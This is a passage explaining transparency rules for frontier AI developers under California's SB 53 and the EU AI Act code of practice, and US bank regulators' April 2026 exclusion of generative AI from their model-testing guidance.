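California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. As enacted, it requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. These are roughly the developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and models trained with very large amounts of computing power. They must publish any material change to the framework, with the reasons for it, within 30 days. With each new or substantially modified frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive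 details, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A developer can therefore comply fully without publishing how often its model sends refunds to the wrong people.

The EU code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act. Signatories keep their model documentation up to date and retain earlier versions for ten years. They give relevant parts to companies that build products on the model, so a European version of the refund company could ask for more than the public card contains. For models with systemic risk, signatories also send a safety report to the AI Office. They must update it when they have reason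 to think its justification no longer holds, and generally at least every six months for their most capable models. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

US bank regulators have long had detailed guidance on testing and monitoring models, but when they revised it in April 2026, they excluded generative AI in a footnote. A bank can still apply the guidance's methods to a customer-support agent that uses generative AI, but it can't treat compliance with the guidance as evidence that the agent is ready.
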